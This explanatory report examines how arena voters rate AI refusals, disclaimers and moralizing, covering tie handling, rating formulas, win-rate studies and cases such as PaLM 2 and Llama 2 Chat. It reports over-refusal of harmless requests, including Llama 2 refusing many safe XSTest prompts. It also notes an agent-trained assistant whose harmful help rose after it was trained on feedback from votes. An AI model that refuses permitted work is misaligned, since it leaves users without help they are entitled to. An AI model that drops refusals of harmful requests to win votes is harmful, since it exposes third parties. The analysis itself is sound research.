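# How arena voters respond to refusals and safety-motivated behavior

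## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking, and what counts as a refusal?

A model arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI chat models, read the answers side by side and vote for the better one. The operators pool the votes into a leaderboard, a public ranking of the models. The best known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Leading developers cite its rankings, and researchers use its votes because there are few other records of so many users' preferences.

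Chat models sometimes decline requests that look dangerous or improper, or comply but add a warning or a remark about the user's morals. Developers build in much of this behavior for safety, and arena voters judge these responses like any others. Whether such caution lowers a model's ranking depends first on how the voting works.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a visitor asks how to get into a flatmate's locked phone to read the messages. The site picks two models and shows their answers, labeled Model A and Model B. Model A gives instructions. Model B declines and suggests talking to the flatmate. The visitor can vote right away or send both models follow-up messages first. The voting options are Model A, Model B, a tie and "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, it excludes any vote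 cast after the reveal from the rankings.

Visitors get no definition of "better". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, that a shared grading rubric would be hard to set for so many different people, so they ask visitors only to compare answers, not to score them.

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the conversation can continue after the vote, but with two new models. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round; after a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each receives the previous answer from its own side (LMArena, 2025). So if the phone instructions win, the next two models continue a conversation in which an assistant has already given those instructions. Around 70% of votes in that data were the first in their conversation, which limits how much this can matter.

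Many votes name no winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed the site's public log of about 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad." A claim that a model "wins 40% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the denominator includes these votes.

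### From votes to a rating

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, ranked nine models with Elo ratings in its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo, which is also used in chess, adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so recent games weigh more. This suits chess players, who improve with practice, but it suits language models less well because most of them stay fixed after release and the operators have the whole history of battles. LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023 and explained why in another post in its *Chatbot Arena* series.

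The Bradley–Terry model gives each chat model one number and derives every win probability from the difference between two numbers. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The 400 is a convention from chess. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with natural logarithms, so one unit on their scale is about 174 points on this one. The absolute level is also arbitrary. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena set an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and rated all the others relative to it.

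A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses all battles at once, so their order does not matter. Arena gives less weight to frequent pairings so that a model's score does not depend on how often the site showed it.

The formula doesn't allow for ties, so in December 2023 LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reproduces a version of the calculation that counts a decisive vote as two matches with the same result and a tie as one win and one loss, which is the same rule with every number doubled.

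A small example shows what the rule does. Suppose A and B meet 100 times, and A wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. A's win rate is 50% with ties in the denominator and 62.5% without them. Its expected score, meaning wins plus half of ties as a share of all battles, is 60%. Turning the formula around gives the rating gap:

a − b = 400 × log10(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 70 points

Throwing the ties away would have given 89 points from the very same votes.

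"Both are bad" also appears to count as a tie. *Human level representation?*, a forum thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes early rating code that scores both it and the tie button at 0.5. The practice seems to have lasted. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller arena this autumn, fitted its ratings the way Arena does, and gave half a point for either button. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) also describes Arena's method as "ties as half wins". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which records changes to the company's methods, lists no change to the tie rule between July 2025 and late October 2026.

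Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles partway through. Visitors to these battles can pick A, pick B or skip. Arena discards the skips, so these battles contribute no ties.

If both models refuse the request about the phone and the visitor clicks "both are bad", each gets half a point, the same as for a tie between two excellent answers. A model with a 100-point lead needs an average of 0.64 points per battle to keep it, so the tie slightly narrows its lead. Still, a refusal lowers a model's rating most when the opponent answers.

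Chen and colleagues found that voters grew harder to please, with little effect on the ranking. On pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

Giving each model a single rating is also a strong assumption. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply how often A should beat C, regardless of how A and C actually do against each other. Bakshi and colleagues tested this assumption on the same log and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive battles, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as the ratings predict. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the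 leaderboard. But the ratings are least accurate for comparing versions of one model, so a developer who wants to know whether a less cautious update beats its predecessor would do better to look at the head-to-head votes.

The last step is turning ratings into ranks. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Since May 2025, the default leaderboard has also used style control, a correction for answer length and formatting. Arena publishes a rank beside each score, along with a rank spread that gives the best and worst places the model could hold given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. Losing ten points may drop a model several places where scores are close together but none where they are far apart, so effects on ratings and effects on ranks need to be stated separately.

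### Kinds of refusal and caveat

A refusal is an answer that declines the task and gives no substantive help with it. An answer that declines part of a request and does the rest does not count as a refusal. The terms below cover the other distinctions, with invented sample answers.

| Term | Meaning | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | A refusal that cites safety, law or propriety | To a request for a fake bank email: "I can't help write a message meant to trick people out of their passwords." |
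| Technical refusal | A refusal that cites missing ability, access or information | To a question about a share price: "I have no access to live market data, so I can't tell you today's price." |
| Over-refusal | A refusal of a request that is in fact harmless | To a programmer asking how to kill a frozen process: "I can't assist with killing." |
| Disclaimer | A stated reservation in an answer that still attempts the task | To a question about ibuprofen: "I'm not a doctor, but the label dose for adults is usually 200 to 400 mg." |
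| Hedging | Wording that expresses uncertainty about the content | To a question about a bridge: "It probably opened around 1890, though I may have the decade wrong." |
| Moralizing | Unrequested ethical comment on the user or the request | To a request for a joke about a boss: "Here's one, but do ask yourself whether mocking people is kind." |

The researcher Stefan Pasch also separates ethical from technical refusals in an analysis of Arena votes. The distinction matters because only an ethical refusal is a safety measure. A technical refusal, such as when a model cannot look up a share price, reflects a limit on what the model can do. Some refusals can be hard to classify. For example, "I'm unable to access other people's accounts" could be about ability or permission. The public log that Chen and colleagues used has a flag for refusals but no text of prompts or answers, so anyone working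 from that log alone cannot tell ethical refusals from technical ones.

Over-refusal differs from the other categories because it depends on the request rather than the wording of the answer. "I can't help you get into a locked phone" is an over-refusal if the user has forgotten the code to their own phone, but a sensible answer if the phone belongs to their flatmate. Usually neither the model nor a researcher who labels the conversation afterwards can tell whose phone it is, so counts of over-refusal always include guesses about what users intended.

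Disclaimers, hedging and moralizing may irritate the visitor, but they aren't refusals because the answer still attempts the task. A single reply about medicine may contain all three, opening with a disclaimer, hedging on the dose and closing with a lecture about self-medication.

### Why models refuse, and who judges it

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on answers that do what the user asked. This training alone doesn't teach it to treat a request for a fake bank email differently from a request for a cake recipe. Refusals are the main way the model itself separates harmful requests from acceptable ones. Developers want to keep it from helping one person defraud or stalk another, and from giving dangerous advice to a user in crisis. They also have legal and reputational reasons for making it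 refuse.

In the *RSI Arena* experiment, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant. The instructions asked for the strongest possible model and said that people would evaluate it, but did not mention safety. Three of the ten assistants gave more harmful help than the untouched base model on StrongREJECT, a test that measures how far a model assists with harmful requests. The other seven did not, so leaving safety out of the instructions does not reliably produce a more harmful assistant.

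In a second stage, the agents received people's votes on their assistants and trained for three more days. One assistant's StrongREJECT score then rose from 2.6 to 24.5. This isn't enough evidence to blame the votes, since it is one model in ten and the same model also did worse on capability tests. But the feedback was unlikely to prevent such a change, because a vote records only which answer the visitor liked.

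In the text arena, visitors vote on responses to their own prompts, so the person judging a refusal is the person the model turned down, not a neutral party. Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs". The visitor in the example needs a way into the phone, which Model A provides and Model B refuses to provide. The flatmate, who has the most to lose, does not get a vote.

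For a time, Arena also counted votes from people other than the prompt's author, but only for video. Its video battles ran on the chat platform Discord, where anyone in the channel could vote on anyone's prompt, and Arena kept a separate category for votes by the prompt's author. It dropped that category in March 2026 because video battles had moved to its own website, where only the author could vote. The other voters on Discord were still judging clips as viewers, and nobody had recruited them to speak for people the clips might hurt.

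The voter's verdict still has value. Some visitors type a harmful request only to test whether a model will comply, and may well vote for the refusal. If the phone is the visitor's own, a vote against Model B is a fair complaint about an over-refusal, and no one is better placed to make it. But the leaderboard can't distinguish that vote from one by the visitor spying on a flatmate, so both take the same number of points from Model B.

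## How much less often does a refusal win a vote?

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, sorted nearly 100,000 arena answers by whether they declined the request and compared how people voted on them. Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles and ordinary answers won 36%. Both figures count ties as battles but not as wins. The gap is too large for any likely flaw in the study to account for all of it, but its exact size is less certain because it depends on what kind of answer the refusal was compared with and how one interprets a tie.

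### Sorting the answers

Pasch started from a public release of 57,477 battles and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor sent only one prompt before voting. In a longer conversation, a visitor may rephrase a request the model declined or try to trick it into complying, and the vote then covers the whole exchange. Each remaining battle has two answers, so there were 99,876 to sort.

No existing tool separated ethical from technical refusals, so Pasch built one. He searched for phrases that often signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", and found them in about 6,700 battles. Both answers in 1,750 of these battles, 3,500 in all, were then labeled by hand as an ethical refusal, technical refusal, ethical disclaimer, technical disclaimer, or "normal" for everything else. An answer that cited both ethics and a technical limit counted as ethical. An answer that declined but offered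 something else, such as a legal alternative to a drug, still counted as a refusal, so the refusals include some friendly and fairly useful replies as well as one-line rejections.

Pasch used these labels to train RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. On test prompts left out of training, its label matched the hand label for 88% of answers. The best of the simpler methods he tried reached 80%, and picking among five labels at random would give 20%.

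That 88% applies to the hand-labeled sample, where the keyword search made refusals unusually common. Ethical refusals made up 17% of the sample but only 2.7% of the full dataset, by the classifier's count. If the classifier mistook one in a hundred normal answers for an ethical refusal, about 870 of the 2,655 ethical refusals it reported, or a third, would be false. Pasch gives the classifier's overall accuracy but not its accuracy for each label, so the actual number of false cases is hard to estimate. They would probably raise the measured win rate, since the mislabeled answers did attempt the task. The true win rate of ethical refusals could therefore be below 8%.

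The hand labels also come from a single person. As a check, Pasch had GPT-4-turbo label the same 3,500 answers. Agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sample of 50 disagreements, he judged the human label correct in 49. The paper mentions no second person who labeled answers or reviewed the disagreements, so that result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, some of GPT-4-turbo's errors were clear, such as classifying a playful "Yes, I can bench press 100 pounds" as a refusal.

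### Wins, losses and ties

The table gives Pasch's results for normal answers and the two kinds of refusal. The last two columns follow from his rounded percentages.

| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | 35.5% |
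| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 28.5% |

Ethical refusals lost more than six battles for every one they won, and technical refusals lost about three. Disclaimers did far better than either.

Pasch suggests that voters find "I don't have live data" understandable, while an ethical refusal can seem overcautious or patronizing. He may well be right, but he can't test this with these data because voters don't give reasons. Another possible explanation is that ethical refusals compete against better answers, since the other model may be able to do what the voter asked. If one model says it can't look up today's share price, the other usually can't either, and the best it can offer may be an old or invented figure.

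An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. This figure best fits the earlier example of the locked phone. The overall rate is higher because some ethical refusals faced another refusal or a disclaimer, which were easier to beat.

Prompts that draw refusals are probably unusual and may be hard to answer well, but that doesn't explain the 4% figure. Both models in a battle get the same prompt, and in these battles the other model answered it. The figure doesn't show how the refusing model would have done if it had complied, and its answer might have been worse than its opponent's anyway. Finding out would require deciding at random whether a model refuses, which nobody did on the arena.

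### What the regression adds

Raw win rates mix several things together. A model that refuses a lot may be a better or worse writer in general, and refusals tend to be short, while arena voters tend to like long answers. Pasch used a linear regression to separate these influences. In words, the model is:

chance of winning = baseline + effect of the answer's type + effect of the opponent's type of answer + effects of both answers' length and similarity to the prompt + a term for each model

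"Similarity" measures how close an answer is in meaning to the prompt. The effect of an ethical refusal is the estimated difference in win rate between an ethical refusal and a normal answer when both come from the same model, have the same length and similarity, and face the same kind of opponent.

Pasch estimates that ethical refusals win 37.5 percentage points less often and lose 32 points more often. Technical refusals win 21.4 points less often and lose 16.2 points more often. The regression counts each battle once, from the side of one of its two answers, so refusals by the opponent provide a rough check on these estimates. When the opponent gave an ethical refusal, it won 37.0 points less often, which is nearly the same.

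The estimate depends on including a term for each model. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) ran a similar regression on the same battles without that term and found a drop of 32 points for ethical refusals. The difference suggests that voters otherwise liked the models that gave these refusals, which hid part of the penalty when the term was left out. This is only weak evidence, because the estimated effect of length also changed between the two versions.

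Controlling for length is more debatable. An answer one standard deviation longer won 7.9 points more often. With length controlled, the regression compares a refusal with an equally short normal answer, although the voter could often have had a much longer one. That is the right comparison for testing whether voters dislike refusals as such, but in an estimate of what a model loses by refusing, the effect of the shorter answer arguably should be included.

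The 37.5-point estimate also can't be taken literally, because subtracting it from the 36% win rate of normal answers gives a win rate below zero. This can happen because the regression adds effects together, as if refusing lowered the win rate by the same number of points whether the opponent answered or also refused. The plain 4% win rate is a better guide for predicting a single battle.

The paper's main table also misprints the effect of an ethical refusal on ties as 0.005. The correct figure is 0.055, which appears in the appendix. Every battle ends in a win, a loss or a tie, so the three effects must sum to zero, and the effects on wins and losses are −0.375 and 0.320. An ethical refusal therefore makes a tie 5 or 6 percentage points more likely, rather than the half a point the main table implies.

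### Do voters forgive a refusal when the request is harmful?

Voters might mind a refusal less when the request was plainly bad. To test this, Pasch ran the prompts behind all 2,655 ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text into categories such as violence, hate and illicit activity. It flagged 796 prompts. The other 70% included dark jokes, hypothetical scenarios and questions about cheating in video games.

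On flagged prompts, ethical refusals won 11% of battles, lost 43% and tied 45%. On unflagged prompts, they won 7%, lost 55% and tied 38%. With this many battles, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pasch concludes that voters accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate, and that developers could reduce the penalty by refusing fewer borderline requests.

But the opponent's response may explain some or all of this. A prompt that is bad enough for the classifier to flag is also more likely to make the other model refuse. If both models refuse, neither can lose to a helpful answer, so losses should fall and ties should rise even if voters are no more forgiving than usual. This matches the data, in which losses are 12 points lower on flagged prompts, ties are 7 points higher and wins only 4 points higher. Comparing flagged and unflagged prompts only in battles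 where the opponent gave a normal answer would show whether voters are more forgiving, but Pasch doesn't report that comparison. Either way, ethical refusals still lost about four times as often as they won on flagged prompts.

The classifier judges only the text of the prompt, not what the user intends, so the 70% also can't be taken as a rate of over-refusal. Pasch calls the refusals of unflagged prompts "potentially overcautious".

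He also breaks the flagged prompts down by category. Refusals of hate and illicit requests won most often, 15 to 17% of the time. These numbers are less certain. The hate category has only 41 prompts, so its 17% is seven wins, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%.

Some rows of the table are also suspiciously alike. Pasch lists 15% wins, 34% losses and 51% ties for both "illicit" (443 prompts) and "illicit violent" (199 prompts), and 5% wins, 57% losses and 38% ties for both "sexual" (42 prompts) and "violence" (234 prompts). Two neighboring pairs that match on all three figures look like a copying error, although the two illicit rows might naturally be close because a prompt can fall into more than one category. A reader can't tell which rows are right, so the split between flagged and unflagged prompts is a safer basis for conclusions than any single category.

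### What does a tie mean when a model has refused?

Ties have a large effect on how much a refusal lowers a model's leaderboard score. Arena counts a tie as half a point, and under that rule ethical refusals earned an average of 28.5 points per 100 battles, with 8 from wins and 20.5 from ties.

Arena visitors could vote "tie" or "both are bad", but Pasch's data have only one kind of tie, which almost certainly combines the two. Ties make up about 31% of his battles, which is much closer to the combined share of the two votes in Chen and colleagues' larger log than to the share of plain ties alone. A tie involving a refusal could therefore mean that the visitor was testing the models and approved of both refusals, that the visitor wanted help and got none from either, or that one model refused and the other wrote something useless.

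Chen and colleagues report that 17.1% of votes were "both are bad" across 1,260,967 battles between models that had not changed. The share was 16.6% in the 1,197,586 of these battles with no flagged refusal. By a rough calculation, it was between 25% and 28% in the remaining 63,381, which had a refusal. Visitors thus rejected both answers about one and a half times as often when at least one model had refused.

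This suggests that more than half of the ties in Pasch's refusal battles were complaints, since roughly 40% of those battles ended in some kind of tie. The comparison is loose because the two datasets cover different battles and define refusals differently. According to Chatbot Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, the operators detected refusals by simple keyword matching, with phrases such as "I can't assist". The flag in the log probably works the same way, in which case it misses refusals with unusual wording.

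Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie mostly should not count as evidence that two models are equally good. They went through each of three sets of arena battles in chronological order, predicting every result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes. When they skipped the updates for draws, their predictions improved for all four rating systems they tried, by 0.5 to 3.0% on average in relative terms. The gain for Bradley–Terry was 1.1%. Skipping the same number of battles at random brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come merely from using less data.

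To find out what draws do reflect, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where two competent models will tend to give the same answer. How close the two models were in rating made little difference. Tang and colleagues didn't look at refusals, but their argument extends to them. If nearly every model refuses a prompt, we can learn something about the prompt from a tie, but very little about which model is better.

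Ties do, however, seem to carry some information about how well matched two models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports tie rates for pairs of arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median pair tied 11.4% of the time, but pairs with nearly even results tied 21.1% of the time. Across all pairs, the tie rate tended to fall as the stronger model's lead grew (correlation −0.575).

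The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues compared overall ratings, and two models can have similar ratings without being evenly matched head to head. The lower tie rates in the 2026 paper also suggest that it leaves out "both are bad" votes, which matter most for refusals.

The treatment of ties matters a great deal for refusals. Under Arena's current rule, which counts each tie as half a point, a model that gave only ethical refusals and got Pasch's average results would rate about 160 points below its average opponent. If the operators dropped ties, it would win 14% of the remaining battles and rate about 320 points below. The current rule therefore softens the penalty for refusing.

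Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research version of a more recent set of arena votes, gives each model half a point for a tie but nothing for "both are bad". If both models refuse and the visitor votes "both are bad", neither scores. This makes sense as a measure of satisfaction, but it would penalize two models that were both right to decline.

### Human voters and model judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human voters to pick the better of two answers, because it is much cheaper. Pasch tested whether these model judges treat refusals as people do. He gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B the same prompts and pairs of answers, without model names, and asked each to choose the better answer or declare a tie.

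| Type of refusal | Judge | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Human voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
| Technical | Human voters | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |

GPT-4o chose ethical refusals almost four times as often as human voters did. That comparison exaggerates the difference because GPT-4o rarely declares a tie. For normal answers, it did so 9% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Ethical refusals lost about as often when GPT-4o judged them (50%) as when people did (51%), so much of the gap comes from battles that people called a tie and GPT-4o awarded to the refusal.

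Leaving out ties shrinks the gap between GPT-4o's verdicts and people's votes but doesn't remove it. Ethical refusals then win 38% of the time with GPT-4o and 14% with people, while technical refusals win 31% and 26%. A general reluctance to call ties can't explain why the gap is so much larger for ethical refusals.

The regressions gave similar results. People chose ethical refusals 32 points less often than comparable normal answers, while GPT-4o chose them only 12 points less often. Both chose technical refusals about 20 points less often. Llama 3 70B chose ethical refusals 23 points less often and technical ones 29 points less often. People therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models penalized technical refusals more.

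Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" in the model judges. He thinks that because developers train these models to decline harmful requests, the models also favor other models' refusals. This fits the results, but testing it would require comparing judges with and without that training, which he didn't do. Apart from any effect of training, GPT-4o has no use for the answer when a visitor asks how to unlock a phone, so it can assess a refusal without the visitor's disappointment.

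Pasch deliberately leaves open which judge is right. A developer who tunes a model on GPT-4o's verdicts will get a different signal about refusals from one who tunes it on arena votes, even if GPT-4o and arena voters agree on ordinary prompts.

### Is there newer evidence?

The models in Pasch's data date from 2023 and 2024, and today's models may refuse different requests and word their refusals differently. Two other analyses from 2025 support his main result, though neither repeats his breakdown by type of refusal.

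Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied which traits of an answer go along with winning. They took 10,000 English-language battles from June to August 2024 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark, for each trait, which of the two answers showed it more. They then compared these marks with the votes. Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1 and combines two quantities:

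strength = agreement beyond chance × share of battles in which the trait separates the answers

"Refuses to answer the question" had a strength of −0.05, which put it among the five traits most strongly associated with losing. "A more avoidant tone" had a strength of −0.07. More structured formatting, the trait most strongly associated with winning, had a strength of 0.17.

The strength of −0.05 is small partly because refusals are rare. If a refusal separated the two answers in 7% of battles, agreement beyond chance would be about −0.7, which means that voters preferred the refusing answer in only 15% of those battles. The 7% is hypothetical and does not come from the paper, but the example shows that a strength of −0.05 is compatible with a penalty as large as the one Pasch found. Findeis and colleagues caution that the measure captures only correlation.

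In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) fitted a discrete-choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what people value from what they choose, to arena votes. The model covers both how risky a prompt users decide to write and which answer they then prefer. They find that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open-source models compete with them on risky prompts. This means that voters on those prompts will often prefer a somewhat worse answer to a refusal.

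These findings all concern refusals from models that are now at least two years old. No published study seems to have measured how refusals fared in votes cast in 2025 or 2026. Such a study could use the battles behind Stanford AIMS Lab's dataset, which cover 53 models and record ties separately from "both are bad" votes. With a classifier like Pasch's, a researcher could count how many voters rejected both answers when one or both models refused.

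## Did models that refused often rank lower because they refused?

Some models that refused often probably ranked lower because of it, though refusals seem to explain a few dozen rating points at most. The best evidence that refusals lowered a model's rating comes from Google's PaLM 2. Refusals may also account for much of the modest gap between Llama 2 Chat or Claude 2.1 and comparable models, but they explain very little of the drop between two versions of GPT-4. A model usually loses a battle when it refuses, but most prompts don't lead to a refusal, so it helps to first estimate how much a given refusal rate could lower a rating.

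### From refusal rate to rating points

Pasch's regression found that an ethical refusal wins 37.5 percentage points less often than a comparable normal answer and ties 5.5 points more often. Since a tie counts half, the expected score in that battle falls by

0.375 − ½ × 0.055 ≈ 0.35

Now take a model that would score 50% against its opponents if it never refused. If it refuses a share r of all prompts, its expected score becomes

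S = 0.50 − 0.35 × r

and its rating falls by 400 × log10((1 − S) / S). When r is 10%, S is 0.465, and the loss is 400 × log10(0.535 / 0.465), or about 24 points.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a smaller drop of 0.23. This is the difference in expected score between normal answers and ethical refusals in Pasch's data, calculated without a regression.

| Share of prompts refused | Expected score (drop of 0.35) | Rating points lost (drop of 0.35) | Rating points lost (drop of 0.23) |
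|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 49.1% | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 46.5% | 24 | 16 |
| 20% | 43.0% | 49 | 32 |

Each extra percentage point of refusals thus lowers a model's rating by about 2.4 points. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, the top model scored 1,527. Losing 7 points would have tied it with the second-place model, losing 24 would have tied it with the seventh, and losing 49 would have taken it out of the top fifteen.

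These numbers compare a model with the same model if it never refused. Its rivals refuse too, and the 2.7% in the first row is the average refusal rate across all the answers Pasch studied. A model that refuses 10% of prompts is therefore about 24 points behind a version of itself that never refuses, but only about 18 points behind a typical rival of equal quality that refuses 2.7%. If every model refused equally often, refusals would not lower any model's ranking.

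The calculation also assumes that the model would have done about as well on the prompts it refused as it does on the rest. Refusing lowers its score less if it mostly refuses prompts it would have answered badly, or if the other models refuse the same prompts. The effect could also be larger than calculated, because the 0.35 excludes any penalty for a refusal being short, and the early leaderboards didn't correct for length.

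Technical refusals lower a model's rating less. Pasch's estimates for them imply a drop of about 0.19 per battle, so a model that declined 10% of prompts because it lacked the ability or access would lose about 13 points.

The largest uncertainty is r, which must be the share of prompts that a model refuses on the arena. Nobody seems to have published that figure for the models below. But one can also solve the formula for r to find the refusal rate that would explain a given gap in ratings, then judge whether that rate is believable.

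### PaLM 2

PaLM 2 joined the arena in May 2023 and came sixth of 17 models, with a rating of 1042 after about 1,800 battles. In *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), LMSYS, which ran the arena, called it "more strongly regulated" than other models. LMSYS roughly estimated that PaLM 2 lost 20.9% of its battles because it refused to answer, and 30.8% of its battles against chatbots outside the top four.

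It isn't clear what these are percentages of. The 30.8% can't be a share of all PaLM 2's battles, because the same post reports that it lost only 21.6% of them to chatbots outside the top four for any reason. It is most likely a share of those losses, which would mean PaLM 2 lost about 6.7% of all its battles (0.308 × 21.6%) by refusing against a weaker chatbot.

The 20.9% is then probably a share of losses too. LMSYS doesn't give PaLM 2's total losses, but if it lost 40 to 50% of its battles, it would have lost 8 to 10% of all its battles because of refusals. Taking the 20.9% literally would make that share more than twice as high.

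Suppose PaLM 2 had answered in those battles and earned half a point in each on average. For a model near an even score, that would add 30 to 35 rating points if the 20.9% is a share of losses, and about 75 if it is a share of all battles. PaLM 2 was 12 points behind fifth place and 101 behind fourth. So refusals could easily have lowered PaLM 2's rank by one place, but even the larger gain would not have brought it level with GPT-3.5-turbo in fourth.

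The pattern of PaLM 2's losses also suggests that refusals lowered its rank. A refusal loses to almost any real answer, however poor. The refusing model might well have lost to a strong opponent anyway, but it would normally have beaten a weak one. A model that refuses often should therefore do worse than its rating suggests against weak opponents and better against strong ones, which is what LMSYS found. PaLM 2 did relatively well against the top four and won 53% of its battles with Vicuna, the open model ranked just above it. Yet it lost 21.6% of its battles to chatbots outside the top four, compared with 12.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its refusal losses, 6.7% of battles, account for at most about three quarters of that difference, since PaLM 2 would have lost some of those battles with a proper answer too.

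It is much less certain that PaLM 2 lost these battles because of its *safety training*. The operators' examples of what it refused include questions in Chinese, Spanish and Hebrew, requests to act as a Linux terminal, questions containing code, and easy, uncontroversial factual questions. Some of these refusals may have been overcautious safety behavior, but PaLM 2 more likely declined to answer in Hebrew because it couldn't handle the language. It came 16th on a leaderboard restricted to non-English conversations. The operators also found its reasoning weak on fairly simple problems.

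LMSYS then recalculated the ratings without the conversations that PaLM 2 had failed to answer. This would have been the most direct test of the question, but LMSYS removed all non-English conversations in the same step, so any gain mixes the effect of refusals with the effect of language. LMSYS rightly called the result a "hypothetical upper bound" on PaLM 2's rating, since PaLM 2 might have lost some of the deleted comparisons even if it had answered.

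They also saw a flaw in their method, which was that casual users are more likely to punish a model for abstaining than for being subtly wrong. If PaLM 2 declined a question because it was unsure and a weaker chatbot made something up, a visitor who didn't know the answer would probably vote for the made-up one. PaLM 2's rank would then partly reflect a penalty for admitting ignorance, which is different from a penalty for caution about harm.

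### Llama 2 Chat

Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat became well known for refusing harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this in *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process. With Meta's default system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%.

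In December 2023, LMSYS published a rating of 1069 for the model, based on 8,659 votes. Two other models on the list, Tulu 2 DPO 70B (1105) and WizardLM 70B (1096), came from developers who started with the same base model and trained it into an assistant in their own way. The gaps of 36 and 27 points are too large to be chance with this many votes. They also can't come from model size or the first round of training, because all three models share both.

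For refusals to explain the whole gap, Llama 2 Chat would have needed to refuse 11 to 15% more of the arena's prompts than these two models. That is conceivable, since it refused 14 to 38% of the *XSTest* prompts, but those are harmless questions written to sound dangerous, and few arena visitors set out to write such questions. *XSTest* refusal rates carry over badly to the arena. If Llama 2 Chat had refused 38% of arena prompts, the formula implies that refusals lowered its rating by about 95 points and that it would have rated 1164 without them, above one of the two versions of GPT-4.

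The second stage of training affects the length, clarity and organization of answers as well as refusals, and Tulu 2 and WizardLM may have been better in those respects. Their order stayed the same after Arena introduced style control, which removes some of these differences. In November 2026, Arena still ranked WizardLM 70B 365th, Tulu 2 373rd and Llama 2 70B Chat 378th out of 427. But NVIDIA's SteerLM version of the same base model ranked below all three, at 383rd, and there is no reason to think it refused more than Meta's, so other factors can evidently lower a model's rank by as much.

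### Claude 1 to Claude 2.1

Claude's ratings went down as the version numbers went up. In the December 2023 ratings, Claude 2.1 scored 1118, 10 points above Claude Instant 1, Anthropic's older and cheaper model, and 6 above GPT-3.5-turbo. Differences that small could be chance. A March 2024 table in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* lists twelve models, with the original Claude 1 in tenth place at 1146. Neither Claude 2.0 nor Claude 2.1 is in the table.

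Claude 2.1's rating of 1118 was 28 points below Claude 1's 1146, but ratings from different months aren't strictly comparable. An unchanged version of GPT-4 rose from 1153 to 1158 over the same period, so the scale may have drifted upward by about 5 points. That leaves a gap of perhaps 25 points. For refusals to account for all of it, Claude 2.1 would have had to decline about 10% more prompts than Claude 1.

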